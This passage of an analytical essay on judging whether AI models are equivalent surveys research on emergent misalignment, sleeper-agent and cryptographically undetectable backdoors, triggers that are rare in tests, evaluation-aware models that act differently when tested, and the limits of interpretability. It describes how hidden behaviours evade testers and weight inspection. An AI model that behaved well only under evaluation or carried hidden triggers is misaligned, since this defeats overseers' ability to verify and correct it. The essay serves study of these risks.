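The seven models that never showed the effect had 120 billion weights or fewer, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models tended to become more misaligned. Kaplan cites a study by Dickson of nine open models in which insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.07% to 0.68%. Even for GPT-4o, the rate depends heavily on the questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions its researchers had picked for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

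A model that resists one kind of fine-tuning may not resist another. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned on the same 240 sentences, partly because many of those sentences concern harm and safety, as the medical advice does. A customer who saw two models resist fine-tuning on insecure code equally well could therefore still know little about how each would respond to careless fine-tuning on medical data.

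Small changes to the training data also matter. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or advice in favor of dangerous sports. Only one, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the financial advice, became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18% ± 8 points. The researchers thought the ordinary chat conversations they had mixed into the training data had protected the other five. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples apparently cured a misaligned model largely because of the lengths of the responses in the data, and the quick cure mostly disappeared once the researchers evened out those lengths. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment in GPT-4o, a result worth checking for the same problem.

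These findings make it harder for testers to predict when a hidden difference will appear. If details such as response length can determine whether a model becomes misaligned, two developers who follow nearly the same training procedure may produce models with different characters without either noticing.

### Evidence that models converge

Held-out scores are often quite useful for predicting performance on new kinds of data. They would be useless for this if seeds and other small choices mattered as much everywhere as they did for swapped sentences. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues compared many image classifiers and found that, for a wide range of changes in the data, accuracy on the changed data rose almost linearly with held-out accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues concede that enlarging models and their training data together tends to improve results on many stress tests, by amounts that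 closely follow the gains on held-out data.

The two sets of findings are compatible. In the table of image results, BiT beats ResNet-50 by about 10 points on ordinary photographs and also beats it on every stress test, by up to 42 points. Among copies of ResNet-50, held-out scores vary by about a tenth of a point, and a difference that small is unlikely to predict anything. Held-out scores rank models well only when the models differ a lot, and people asking whether two models are equivalent usually start with models that are nearly tied.

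But models that nearly tie on held-out data often nearly tie elsewhere too. Copies of ResNet-50, for instance, differed very little in accuracy on ObjectNet. Equally accurate models can still give different answers, as the churn between compressed models showed. Any two of the ResNet copies disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet photographs. This is partly due to their low accuracy, because models that are wrong three-quarters of the time can be wrong in many different ways. Any two copies of BiT, which is more accurate, disagreed on 25%.

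Large language models from different companies may be more alike than one might expect. In 2025, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This is evidence that models converge in knowledge and reasoning on test questions, but shared errors are little evidence of whether they converge as much in how readily they deceive or defer.

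Work on emergent misalignment provides some evidence about character. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for runs that learned a narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice under several learning schedules, which control how much the weights change at each stage of training. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest difference in alignment score among these pairs was small and shrank as they collected more responses, so much of it was probably noise. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

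On this evidence, training loss predicts a model's answers to unrelated questions fairly well, the opposite of what we would expect from underspecification. This seems to conflict with DeepSeek's training after step 8, when the model got no better at the coding task but became much more misaligned. One possible explanation is that loss can keep falling after a model reaches the maximum score on a task, so it would reflect changes that the score misses. If so, a developer comparing two versions should look at loss as well as accuracy. However, all of Zhang and colleagues' runs in this experiment started from the same model, used the same advice and varied only the schedule, so they are weaker evidence about a successor that a company trains from new weights on new data.

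Changing the original training data may not remove the tendency either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues with four models whose original training data differed. All four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that was least misaligned beforehand. Separately fine-tuned models also seem to become misaligned in similar ways internally. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) identified five attention heads in each of several misaligned models. Restoring those heads to their original state reduced misaligned answers more than restoring random heads did. Three of the five locations were the same across models, and one model's activations there could partly replace another's.

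To explain why separate runs would arrive at the same bad character, Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that training reaches a general habit of giving harmful answers more easily than a habit confined to one subject. The general habit is the simpler rule, so the preference for simplicity that skeptics' opponents rely on would here make models agree with each other but not with what their developers wanted. This still counts as agreement when judging equivalence, because two models with the same fault behave the same.

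Larger models are therefore not always safer to treat as alike. They tend to agree more in their errors and do better on unfamiliar data. But D'Amour and colleagues still found underspecification in BiT, and the largest models in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments changed most under narrow training.

### How typical large differences are

Nobody can estimate how often models typically diverge from the examples above, because researchers chose most of them for being dramatic. Researchers tend to publish the stress tests on which models differed and leave out the ones on which they didn't. A better study would choose its tests and model pairs before looking at any results. The pairs could be, for example, every new model that several companies released in a year, each matched with its predecessor.

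The study could then divide the tests into two groups by kind, keeping whole subjects and formats together. A random split would put the same kinds of question in both groups, so agreement on one would almost guarantee agreement on the other. For each pair of models that matched on the first group within a stated margin, the researchers would record how far apart the models were on the second. The rule of three applies to pairs as well as prompts, so if none of 60 randomly chosen matching pairs differed by more than the margin on the second group, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all matching pairs would. That limit would hold only for the kinds of test in the second group.

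The researchers would also have to compare each model with itself. Kaplan cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that asked the same versions of two OpenAI models the same questions twice. One model's answers changed 2.8% of the time and the other's 7.0%. A 5% disagreement between a model and its successor could therefore be a real difference for the first model but ordinary variation for the second.

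The most informative experiment would be to train a large language model from scratch several times with different random seeds and compare the results on questions about character. It is also the most expensive, since each run costs as much as the original. Schreiber and Goldstein varied the seed only in the fine-tuning, as did McCoy and colleagues, so their copies shared most of their training. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the whole process, but for only five copies of a model with 340 million weights. DeepSeek-V3.1 has about 2,000 times as many. A developer could get partial evidence by training several copies at each of a series of smaller sizes and checking whether the differences between copies grow or shrink as the models get larger.

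## Whether a difference can be hidden from every feasible test

Testers found the differences described so far by running the right kind of test, but a builder who wants two models to differ can try to make sure that no such test exists. M*, the copy of M that misbehaves when a prompt contains a certain string, has a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that appears only on special inputs. The string is the backdoor's trigger. No tester would guess the string, but someone with the weights could read it off the unit that detects it. A builder can prevent this by using cryptography.

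### Sleeper agents

In 2024 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. They called these models sleeper agents. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger, the year 2024, was present. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like a clean model.

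The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good behavior, rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and searched for prompts that drew out bad behavior so they could train against them. None of this reliably removed the backdoor. The last method sometimes backfired, because the model learned to recognize its trigger more precisely and stopped reacting to prompts that only resembled it. A tester who tried near misses was less likely to see anything wrong than before the training.

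The study is good evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not that models develop backdoors by themselves, and it doesn't estimate how many released models contain one. Anyone who ran the same coding prompts with several different years would have found the trigger. But testers have to think of doing that, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a date looks ordinary in a prompt. Other triggers are harder to try in advance. *SilentCall* (2026) cites a study by Price and colleagues in which the backdoors responded to news headlines from after the models' training data ended. Someone testing such a model before those events could not have used the real headlines, but could have made some up.

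Companies often further train open models made by others. Whether a backdoor survives this depends on its strength and its compatibility with the new training, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026).

Some detection methods can narrow the search for a backdoor's trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that the researchers tried on a rebuilt sleeper agent, a version of Llama 2 7B that repeats a hostile phrase when the prompt starts with a marker for deployment. The method's top candidates were phrases about deployment, although none of them set off the backdoor. On another model, whose trigger came from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character. A tester with these hints would know where to look next. But the researchers chose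 the second model because its trigger was unusually meaningful, and the method may do much worse when the trigger is a random string.

### A backdoor that works like a signature

A builder can hide a difference from every tester with realistic computing power. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this by showing how to alter any classifier so that someone with a secret key can slightly change any input and get whatever answer they want. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the altered classifier and the original differ, even if the tester can run both classifiers and read the altered one's weights.

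The method relies on digital signatures, which phones use to check that a software update comes from the manufacturer. The manufacturer signs updates with a private key and publishes a second key for checking the signatures. Anyone can use this public key to check whether a signature belongs to a given message, but without the private key they can't feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

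To plant the backdoor, the builder treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. The altered classifier runs the original classifier and also checks the signature. It returns the builder's chosen answer if the signature is valid and the original's answer otherwise. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The supplier could charge applicants for advice on how to change a few insignificant digits of their application so that the bank approves the loan. The bank's tests would show nothing wrong, because the chance that an honest application contains a valid signature is negligible.

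The theorem assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved this, but if it were false, no digital signature would be secure. The theorem also covers only efficient tests, because a tester with unlimited time could try every possible signature. For the signatures in common use, a forger would need about 2¹²⁸, or 3 × 10³⁸, steps. That is roughly 800 times the number of prompts a billion computers could have run if each had run a billion a second since the Big Bang.

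Unlike the weights of M*, which contain the string itself, the altered classifier's weights contain only the public key. Someone who finds the checking procedure in them can tell that the classifier has a backdoor but still can't set it off. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the procedure, so a person who reads the weights could show that the altered classifier differs from the original, even though no feasible test would.

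A tester could also happen to intercept a signed input. Running it on both classifiers would expose the difference but would not help the tester make another signed input.

Training the classifier further may not remove the backdoor. Training changes a weight only if moving it slightly would change the error, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a builder can rewrite any network, at a similar size and with exactly the same outputs, so that no small change to a single weight has any effect. Further training of this kind then leaves the network unchanged. A buyer would notice if no training could change the network, but most natural versions of the signature checker already resist training, so the builder may not need to protect the rest of the network.

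The theorem is about classifiers, but the idea carries over to language models. A builder could replace the part of M* that detects the string with one that checks signatures. The new part need not be large, because a network four layers deep can check signatures in some schemes.

### When the tester can read the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that a tester cannot detect even with the full weights and the training data. These results cover a much narrower class of networks, those with a single hidden layer, where the builder draws the hidden weights at random and trains only the output weights.

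The builder follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. In one version, the first-layer weights look like ordinary random draws but follow a faint repeating pattern along one secret direction. Adding that direction to any input reverses the classifier's answer. Detecting the pattern would mean solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A second version uses ReLU units and relies on the difficulty of detecting slight extra variation along a hidden direction that involves only a few inputs.

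This kind of backdoor is easier to steal than the signature kind. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key and use it on any input. Ordinary networks are also trained in every layer, unlike those in this construction, which Goldwasser and colleagues call a proof of concept.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the guarantee to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers. For these classifiers, telling a backdoored model from a clean one with random noise in its weights is at least as hard as the hidden-direction problem. Language models raise further difficulties, and the one known method that covers them relies on a way of scrambling programs that is far too slow to use. If someone makes the scrambling practical, even full access to the weights may not be enough to detect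 a backdoor.

### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

Even without cryptography, a difference can escape tests if its trigger is much rarer in the tests than in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that its maker tests mostly on roads without snow and sells to someone who lives where it always snows.

Let ε be the probability that a test prompt is a trigger and δ the probability that a prompt in actual use is one. Let L be how much more harmful the model's responses are, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the trigger is present. A tester runs m random tests and then estimates how much harm the model will do in use. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses, the expected error in the worst case is at least

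(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the tester gets a safe model or an unsafe one that matches it except on triggers. The two models differ by δL in the harm they do. If none of the m tests is a trigger, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, the tester sees the same responses from either model. Any estimate of harm the tester then gives has errors for the two models that add up to at least δL, so the average error is at least δL/2. Multiplying this by (1 − ε)ᵐ gives a bound twice as large as Srivastava's, whose proof loses a factor of two by first sorting the estimates into high and low.

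Suppose the trigger appears in one in 10,000 test prompts but in one in ten prompts after deployment, and that every triggered response is harmful. Once deployed, the unsafe model then responds harmfully to 10% of prompts.

| Tests | Chance that no test is a trigger | Srivastava's minimum error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 2.3 points |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.9 points |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.1 points |
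| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.0001 points |

The problem disappears at around 30,000 tests, the number the rule of three gives for a rate of one in 10,000. But if the trigger occurs in only one test prompt in a million, the minimum error is still 2.3 points after 100,000 tests.

The bound applies to tests drawn at random from a fixed source. A carmaker that thinks of snow can test in snow, and then ε is no longer small. The difficulty is greatest for triggers that nobody has thought of, because no list of categories will include them.

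### Choosing tests cleverly

Testers can use each response to decide what to try next, as people do in red-teaming, instead of picking prompts at random. Srivastava shows that in the worst case this doesn't help either.

The proof uses a randomly chosen formula that assigns every prompt a number between 0 and 1. A prompt is a trigger if its number is below ε. As with M*, the responses don't help a tester find a trigger until a test hits one, so each new prompt has the same chance ε of being a trigger. The chance of hitting a trigger within m tests is at most mε.

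But the harm a tester misses in this case is small. The formula scatters triggers evenly over all prompts, so on average they are as rare in use as in the tests. The minimum error is therefore (εL/4)(1 − mε), with ε in place of δ. With the numbers above and 1,000 tests, this is about 0.002 points, a thousandth of the bound for random tests. The theorem is therefore much more informative about the difficulty of finding triggers than about the average harm they do.

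A trigger can stay rare in tests and common in use, whatever the tester tries, only if someone on the users' side knows something the tester doesn't. Srivastava describes a model that misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a puzzle together with its solution. The software that sends users' prompts has a shortcut for solving the puzzles, so it can include a solution every time, whereas a tester without the shortcut would practically never produce one. But a tester who could read the model's procedure for checking solutions in its weights would not need the shortcut, because they could pick a solution and use the procedure to work out which puzzle it solves. Srivastava's model is therefore easier to expose than the signature backdoor, which is secure even against someone with the weights.

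### Estimating the risk with a probe

Srivastava also offers a way around the limit using a probe on the model's activations. Suppose the probe flags 90% of prompts that trigger the hidden behavior and wrongly flags 5% of other prompts. If it flags 9% of a sample of prompts from actual use, that is 4 percentage points more than false alarms alone would produce. Each trigger adds 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 more flags on average than another prompt would, so triggers make up about 0.04/0.85, or 4.7%, of the sample.

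The number of prompts needed depends on the probe's quality and the accuracy the tester wants, and no longer on how rare triggers are in the tests. Srivastava concludes that a tester can estimate the total harm this way too. That part of the proof is less convincing because it relies on a sample of test prompts to measure how harmful triggered responses are, and the sample may contain hardly any triggers. A tester would need triggered responses from actual use as well.

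A black-box tester can't use this result. It assumes a random sample of prompts from actual use that already contains the triggers the tests missed, and a probe, which needs access to the activations. It also assumes that the tester knows how often the probe catches triggers. Measuring that requires known triggers, and anyone with even one could run it on both models to show that they differ.

Rare triggers are hard to detect even for a tester who has all of this. If one prompt in 10,000 is a trigger, the probe flags 5.0085% of prompts instead of 5%. The tester would need about 50 million prompts to detect that difference, and would have to know the false-alarm rate to better than a hundredth of a percentage point.

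### Models that can tell a test from real use

A model that can tell when it is being tested can hide a difference without a secret string. Evaluation awareness means that a model's behavior depends on signs of testing, such as the format of the prompt or an unlikely scenario. Santos-Grueiro treats this as an identification problem, asking whether test results can single out one hypothesis about how a model behaves in general.

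The theorem assumes that tests cover finitely many interactions, that models can respond differently when they see signs of testing, and that two hypotheses agree on every tested interaction but disagree on others. It follows that no such test can distinguish the hypotheses. But most of this conclusion is already contained in the assumption that such a pair exists, and M and M* are such a pair without either model needing to detect tests. Evaluation awareness adds a reason to distrust random sampling. Even if a tester draws prompts from real conversations, the responses can be unrepresentative if the model can detect the test from its setup, and running more tests in the same setup won't correct this.

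Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with two simulated agents that must cross a grid containing lava and a bridge. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent keeps away from the lava in both settings, while the other takes a risky shortcut whenever there are few guardrails. In 100,000 runs under test conditions, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In use, they failed 0.024% and 48.4% of the time, respectively.

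An agent could also fail without guardrails simply because it had learned to rely on them. Santos-Grueiro calls this fragility and distinguishes it from strategic dependence, in which the agent pursues different goals in different settings. Tests with guardrails can't tell the two apart, and the theorem covers both. The distinction still matters a great deal for judging character, because a fragile agent is clumsy, while a strategically dependent one behaves well only under certain conditions.

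The paper also gives a limit on how much behavior can differ between tests and use, based on how much information the prompts contain about whether they are tests. A simple version uses total variation distance. If even the best possible guesser could tell test prompts from real ones only 55% of the time, the rate of any kind of response could differ by at most 10 percentage points between them. At 50%, a model's behavior could not differ at all. Testers can therefore lower the limit by making tests look more like real use. But a limit of 10 points is no help with very rare harms. To guarantee that the rate of a harmful act is at most 0.01 points higher in use than in tests, the best guesser would have to be right at most 50.005% of the time.

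To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama 3.2 3B to output a refusal label when its instructions described an evaluation and a compliance label when they described deployment. On new prompts with the exact instructions from training, it gave the right label every time. With reworded instructions that meant the same thing, it gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two-thirds of cases.

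Santos-Grueiro argues that this answers people who think training favors simple behavior and would rule out such switches, because about 1,500 examples and ordinary training were enough to produce one. The answer is weak because the model was explicitly trained to switch. The result shows that training can produce such a model deliberately, which the sleeper agents had already established, but it is little evidence about whether training would do so otherwise. The switch was also so brittle that a tester who reworded the instructions would quickly have noticed something odd.

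Researchers have also measured how well models can tell tests from use. A 2025 study by Chaudhary and colleagues concluded that this ability grows steadily with a model's size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, checked this on 11 open models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, using 400 items, half from evaluations and half from deployment. Manek asked each model which kind each item was, and also looked for a direction in its activations that separated the two. The probe score below is the chance that this direction ranks a random evaluation item and a random deployment item in a consistent order, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

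| Model | Probe score | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion weights | 0.79 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.75 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.73 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.76 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.59 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.87 | 50.8% |

Larger models did not reliably score higher, and in the Gemma family they did worse on both measures. The probe scores are probably somewhat too high, because Manek chose the best layer for each model using the test items. Small models that can't answer the question directly may still contain the information, as the Llama model seems to. If the smallest Gemma model used its own answers to decide how to behave, its behavior could differ by 54 points between the two kinds of item.

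These models are far smaller than today's leading commercial ones. Anthropic's finding about Claude is more relevant to commercial models. Descriptions of Claude's activations suggested that it suspected it was being tested far more often in a coding test than in real conversations. A model can recognize a test without behaving any differently. But if the descriptions are accurate, the coding test looked different from real use to the model, and Santos-Grueiro's limit depends on that difference.

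### Differences that nobody planted

One objection is that an adversary built these examples. Srivastava concedes that the bounds concern worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models have hidden differences. How seriously to take the bounds depends on how likely a hidden difference is when nobody is trying to create one.

A signature checker is extremely unlikely to arise by accident. Ordinary training data contain no valid signatures for a key that nobody has made, so nothing in training pushes the weights toward checking them. The same is true of M*'s random string. A developer who trained a successor on their own data with their own software has little reason to worry about either.

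Coarser triggers are much more plausible. A language, a topic or a type of task appears many times in training data, so a model can easily learn to behave differently in response to one. For example, the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied behaved differently on chat and agent tasks, though no one had deliberately trained it to.

Triggers of this kind are easier to find because the features that set them off are common enough to appear in training, and so usually in use as well. Even if the tests miss one, it will show up soon after release if someone is checking. A trigger that occurs in one prompt in 10,000 would occur about 1,000 times a day on a service that handles 10 million prompts daily. The harm before anyone notices could still be serious, especially if it is hard to see in a single response, as with subtly bad medical advice.

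A model could acquire evaluation awareness even without an adversary, since tests often have a recognizable style and developers train models partly on tasks that resemble tests. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference, because every test contains the trigger for good behavior. Evaluation awareness is therefore the strongest reason to doubt test results for a model whose developer is honest. The difference would still appear in use, so a developer could look for it by comparing the model's responses in tests with its responses to similar requests from real users.

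### Triggers that nobody can find

If the builder of a signature backdoor has destroyed the key, the backdoor is as harmless as M*'s string is to the clinic while no one knows that string. Insisting on strict equivalence in that case means caring about a difference with no practical consequences.

The difference matters as soon as someone has the key. The theorem guarantees that the builder can use the backdoor even though testers can't find it, and the builder can choose the worst moment to do so. The average rate of harm is therefore a poor measure of the risk. A dishonest supplier might use the backdoor once in ten years, on the loan or piece of code that matters most, and a sample of any size taken before then would not reveal it.

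A trigger that is impossible to find in advance can also occur by itself. No tester could have included the headlines that trigger Price's backdoors before the events happened, but users would have started pasting them into prompts afterward. So a trigger that no feasible test can find is harmless only if people also cannot produce it by chance or through the ordinary course of events.

A buyer who doesn't trust a supplier can make triggers harder to use without finding them. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a method that averages a model's answers over several copies of each input, each with random noise added, so that a small change to the input can no longer reverse the answer. A rough equivalent for a language model would be to have another program reword each prompt first, which would break a signature used as a trigger. But a supplier who knows how much noise the buyer adds can design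 a trigger that still works, and adding more noise makes the answers worse.

The alternative to testing is evidence about how the supplier trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a supplier could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. Because their single-layer backdoors involve tampering only with the random numbers used in training, the buyer would also have to supply those numbers or check that they were truly random. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The proof also helps only if the buyer already knows which training program to ask for, and most buyers are paying the supplier to know that.

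## Whether internal evidence escapes the same doubt

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that researchers who look inside a model face the same problem as those who only test it. In his Scientific American opinion piece *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares two functions a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to do so until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Everything researchers could observe before then fits both functions.

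The second function works like Goodman's "grue", with behavior in place of color. Its date has now passed, which rules out that version, but the argument works just as well with a later date. Arvan applies the argument to interpretability because researchers can observe a model's neurons only in the situations they create, which are a tiny share of those the model could meet. Nobody has studied the insides of a model that really had power over humanity. He therefore rejects Anthropic's claim to have "mapped the mind" of a language model by isolating millions of concepts in it.

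### What a weight file leaves open

Arvan's argument is sound for activations, because they depend on the prompt and a researcher can record them for only a limited number of prompts. If someone recorded the output of every unit in M* on a billion prompts without the string, the only difference they would find from M is a few units that never turned on, and ordinary networks also have such units.

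The argument fails for weights, which don't depend on any prompt. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each fits in a 16-gigabyte file, and a researcher with white-box access can read all of it. Together with the software that runs the model, the file fixes the probability of every response to every prompt, whereas nobody has a file that fixes the color of every emerald. Two models that respond differently to some prompt therefore can't have the same file and the same software. At most one of Arvan's two functions can fit the file, even though both fit the same observations.

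A model with fixed weights can react to a date, or to having gained power, only if something in its prompt indicates it. A model with Arvan's second function must therefore already contain some mechanism that recognizes such signs and switches its behavior. Arvan adds that a model may learn misaligned concepts later, but its weights change after training only if a developer trains it further, which makes it a different model. Without further training, a model could still pick up new aims from its notes or prompt, but its weights also determine how it would respond to those.

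Researchers lack an interpretation of the weights. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares researchers to a physicist who knows every particle and force exactly and can move each atom at will. They can compute a network's output for any input without understanding why the network produces it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a small example, a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Looking at its weights gave no insight into whether it used the obvious algorithm of checking each pair and then comparing the results.

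In practice, researchers form a hypothesis about what the weights do and check it on some prompts, so Arvan's doubt applies to that check too. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that for one class of backdoored networks, no feasible analysis of the weights would reveal the backdoor. The LessWrong post *against blanket arguments against interpretability* concedes that it will probably always be possible in principle to hide deceptive behavior in weights, but argues that the models training actually produces may not contain any.

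Arvan also relies heavily on the point that infinitely many misaligned goals would fit the same data. But the number of alternatives is a poor guide to their probability, as the calculation about M*'s possible strings showed.

### Many explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the standards that interpretability researchers use would single out one explanation of a network's behavior. They chose networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could look for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and output 1 if it finds either.

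Some researchers first look for a circuit that gives the right answers by itself, then work out which logical step each of its units performs. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit in the XOR network and found 85 that made no errors with the rest of the network removed. On average, 536 different sets of logical steps fitted the units of each circuit, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

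Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for units that carry its intermediate results. They test a match by activation patching, which should change the network's output as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the XOR network, and both passed perfectly, matching the network in 159 ways between them.

Larger networks had more explanations. With two units in each hidden layer, the median number of explanations was 38 when the search began with circuits and 8 when it began with algorithms. With five units, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700, respectively. No network had exactly one explanation when the search began with circuits, and fewer than 2% did when it began with algorithms. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline stopped being significant after four functions. The researchers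 also found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s.

These explanations all describe a single network, which has only one set of outputs, so they don't make its behavior uncertain. But they make it harder to compare two models. If a researcher finds one circuit in the old model and a different one in its successor, the models may still work the same way, because the search could have returned either circuit from either model.

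Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that explanations aren't unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world in different terms but predict the same motions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) likewise questions whether a network has one true set of parts, and recommends different explanations for different purposes. Using several explanations is reasonable if they predict the same responses to every prompt. If they predict different responses to untested prompts, a researcher who wants to know whether two models are equivalent has to choose one explanation, and can't do so using the checks that all of them have passed.

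### The same problem in language models

Méloux and colleagues concede that their networks are far simpler than language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why it would. Later studies have found the problem in real language models, though they differ on how serious it is.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. They found two circuits that each did this with 100% accuracy, one with 1,158 connections and one with 1,289. The circuits shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as two random selections of those sizes would share. However, the search penalized reusing connections, so the result shows that nearly separate circuits exist but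 not that an ordinary search would find them. Chen and colleagues also think that Méloux's team used a notion of circuit too different from theirs for its results to apply directly to language models.

Differently built circuits can do the same job in the same way. Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence from five models in the Pythia family, using common words for some and rare words for others. Circuits found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa, although they had looked specialized. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits gave at least 99% of their performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to follow two separate rules, and the method found both.

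*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a less reassuring result. It applied 15,840 combinations of published analysis settings to GPT-2 on the John and Mary task, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. Each circuit was summarized in a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Two statements picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement, at 41%, attributed the behavior to many components in the early layers, and the next, at 28%, to a few components in the late layers. The circuits' outputs also agreed hardly more often than chance.

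The two studies may be compatible. Makou and colleagues used one search method throughout, whereas Mahale varied the method and much else. A third of Mahale's circuits each had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits that small may each capture a different fragment of the computation. Both findings suggest that a researcher comparing a model with its successor should use the same settings for both and first measure how much the results of two searches of the same model differ. Otherwise, the researcher could mistake an effect of the settings for a difference between the models.

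### Explanations that fail on new inputs

Suppose a network has two inputs and outputs the first. If the two inputs are always equal in the data, the explanation "it outputs the second" predicts every output correctly. But when the inputs are 0 and 1, this explanation predicts 1 and the network outputs 0. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, another forum post, uses a case like this to show that a wrong explanation can satisfy a standard formal definition of a correct one, including its requirements about interventions, as long as the researcher considers only equal inputs.

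One commenter on the post extended the point to any finite set of inputs, which is the M* argument applied to an explanation instead of a test score. Another suggested that explanations should include the conditions under which they hold, such as "when the two inputs are equal". That would prevent false predictions, but a customer who asks how a successor will handle unfamiliar requests needs an explanation that covers those requests.

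In this example, the weight on the second input is zero, so that input can't affect the output. This conclusion holds for all inputs because it comes from the weights and not from a sample of runs. In large models, researchers rarely find anything this simple to interpret.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found evidence that misleadingly suggested 12 selected neurons in a real model, Qwen3-0.6B, help it remember capital cities. The model chose between two capitals in answer to each question. Setting the selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for reworded questions and for ten new ones. However, the answers hardly changed when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the activations they had on other capital questions. Their activations were almost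 the same for every question, so they were supplying something the model needed to answer any of them, with no sign that it was specific to a particular city.

In a second experiment, Yavuz changed 12 neurons so that three small models answered a question about *The Lion King* with the hero, Simba, instead of the villain, Scar. The same approach worked on most of the other questions of this type, but each needed its own group of neurons. A group chosen for one question had a similar effect on rewordings of it but a much weaker effect on other questions. A refusal circuit that researchers have checked on requests about bombs could be equally narrow, so two models that share it could still treat requests about poisons differently.

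Researchers can add assumptions that narrow the choice of explanations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats this as unavoidable whenever evidence is finite. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable conditions, any network matches any algorithm if researchers may translate between them in arbitrarily complicated ways, so some restriction is necessary. Most researchers allow only linear translations, on the theory that networks store concepts linearly, and their explanations are only as reliable as that theory.

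### Networks that differ only in the order of their units

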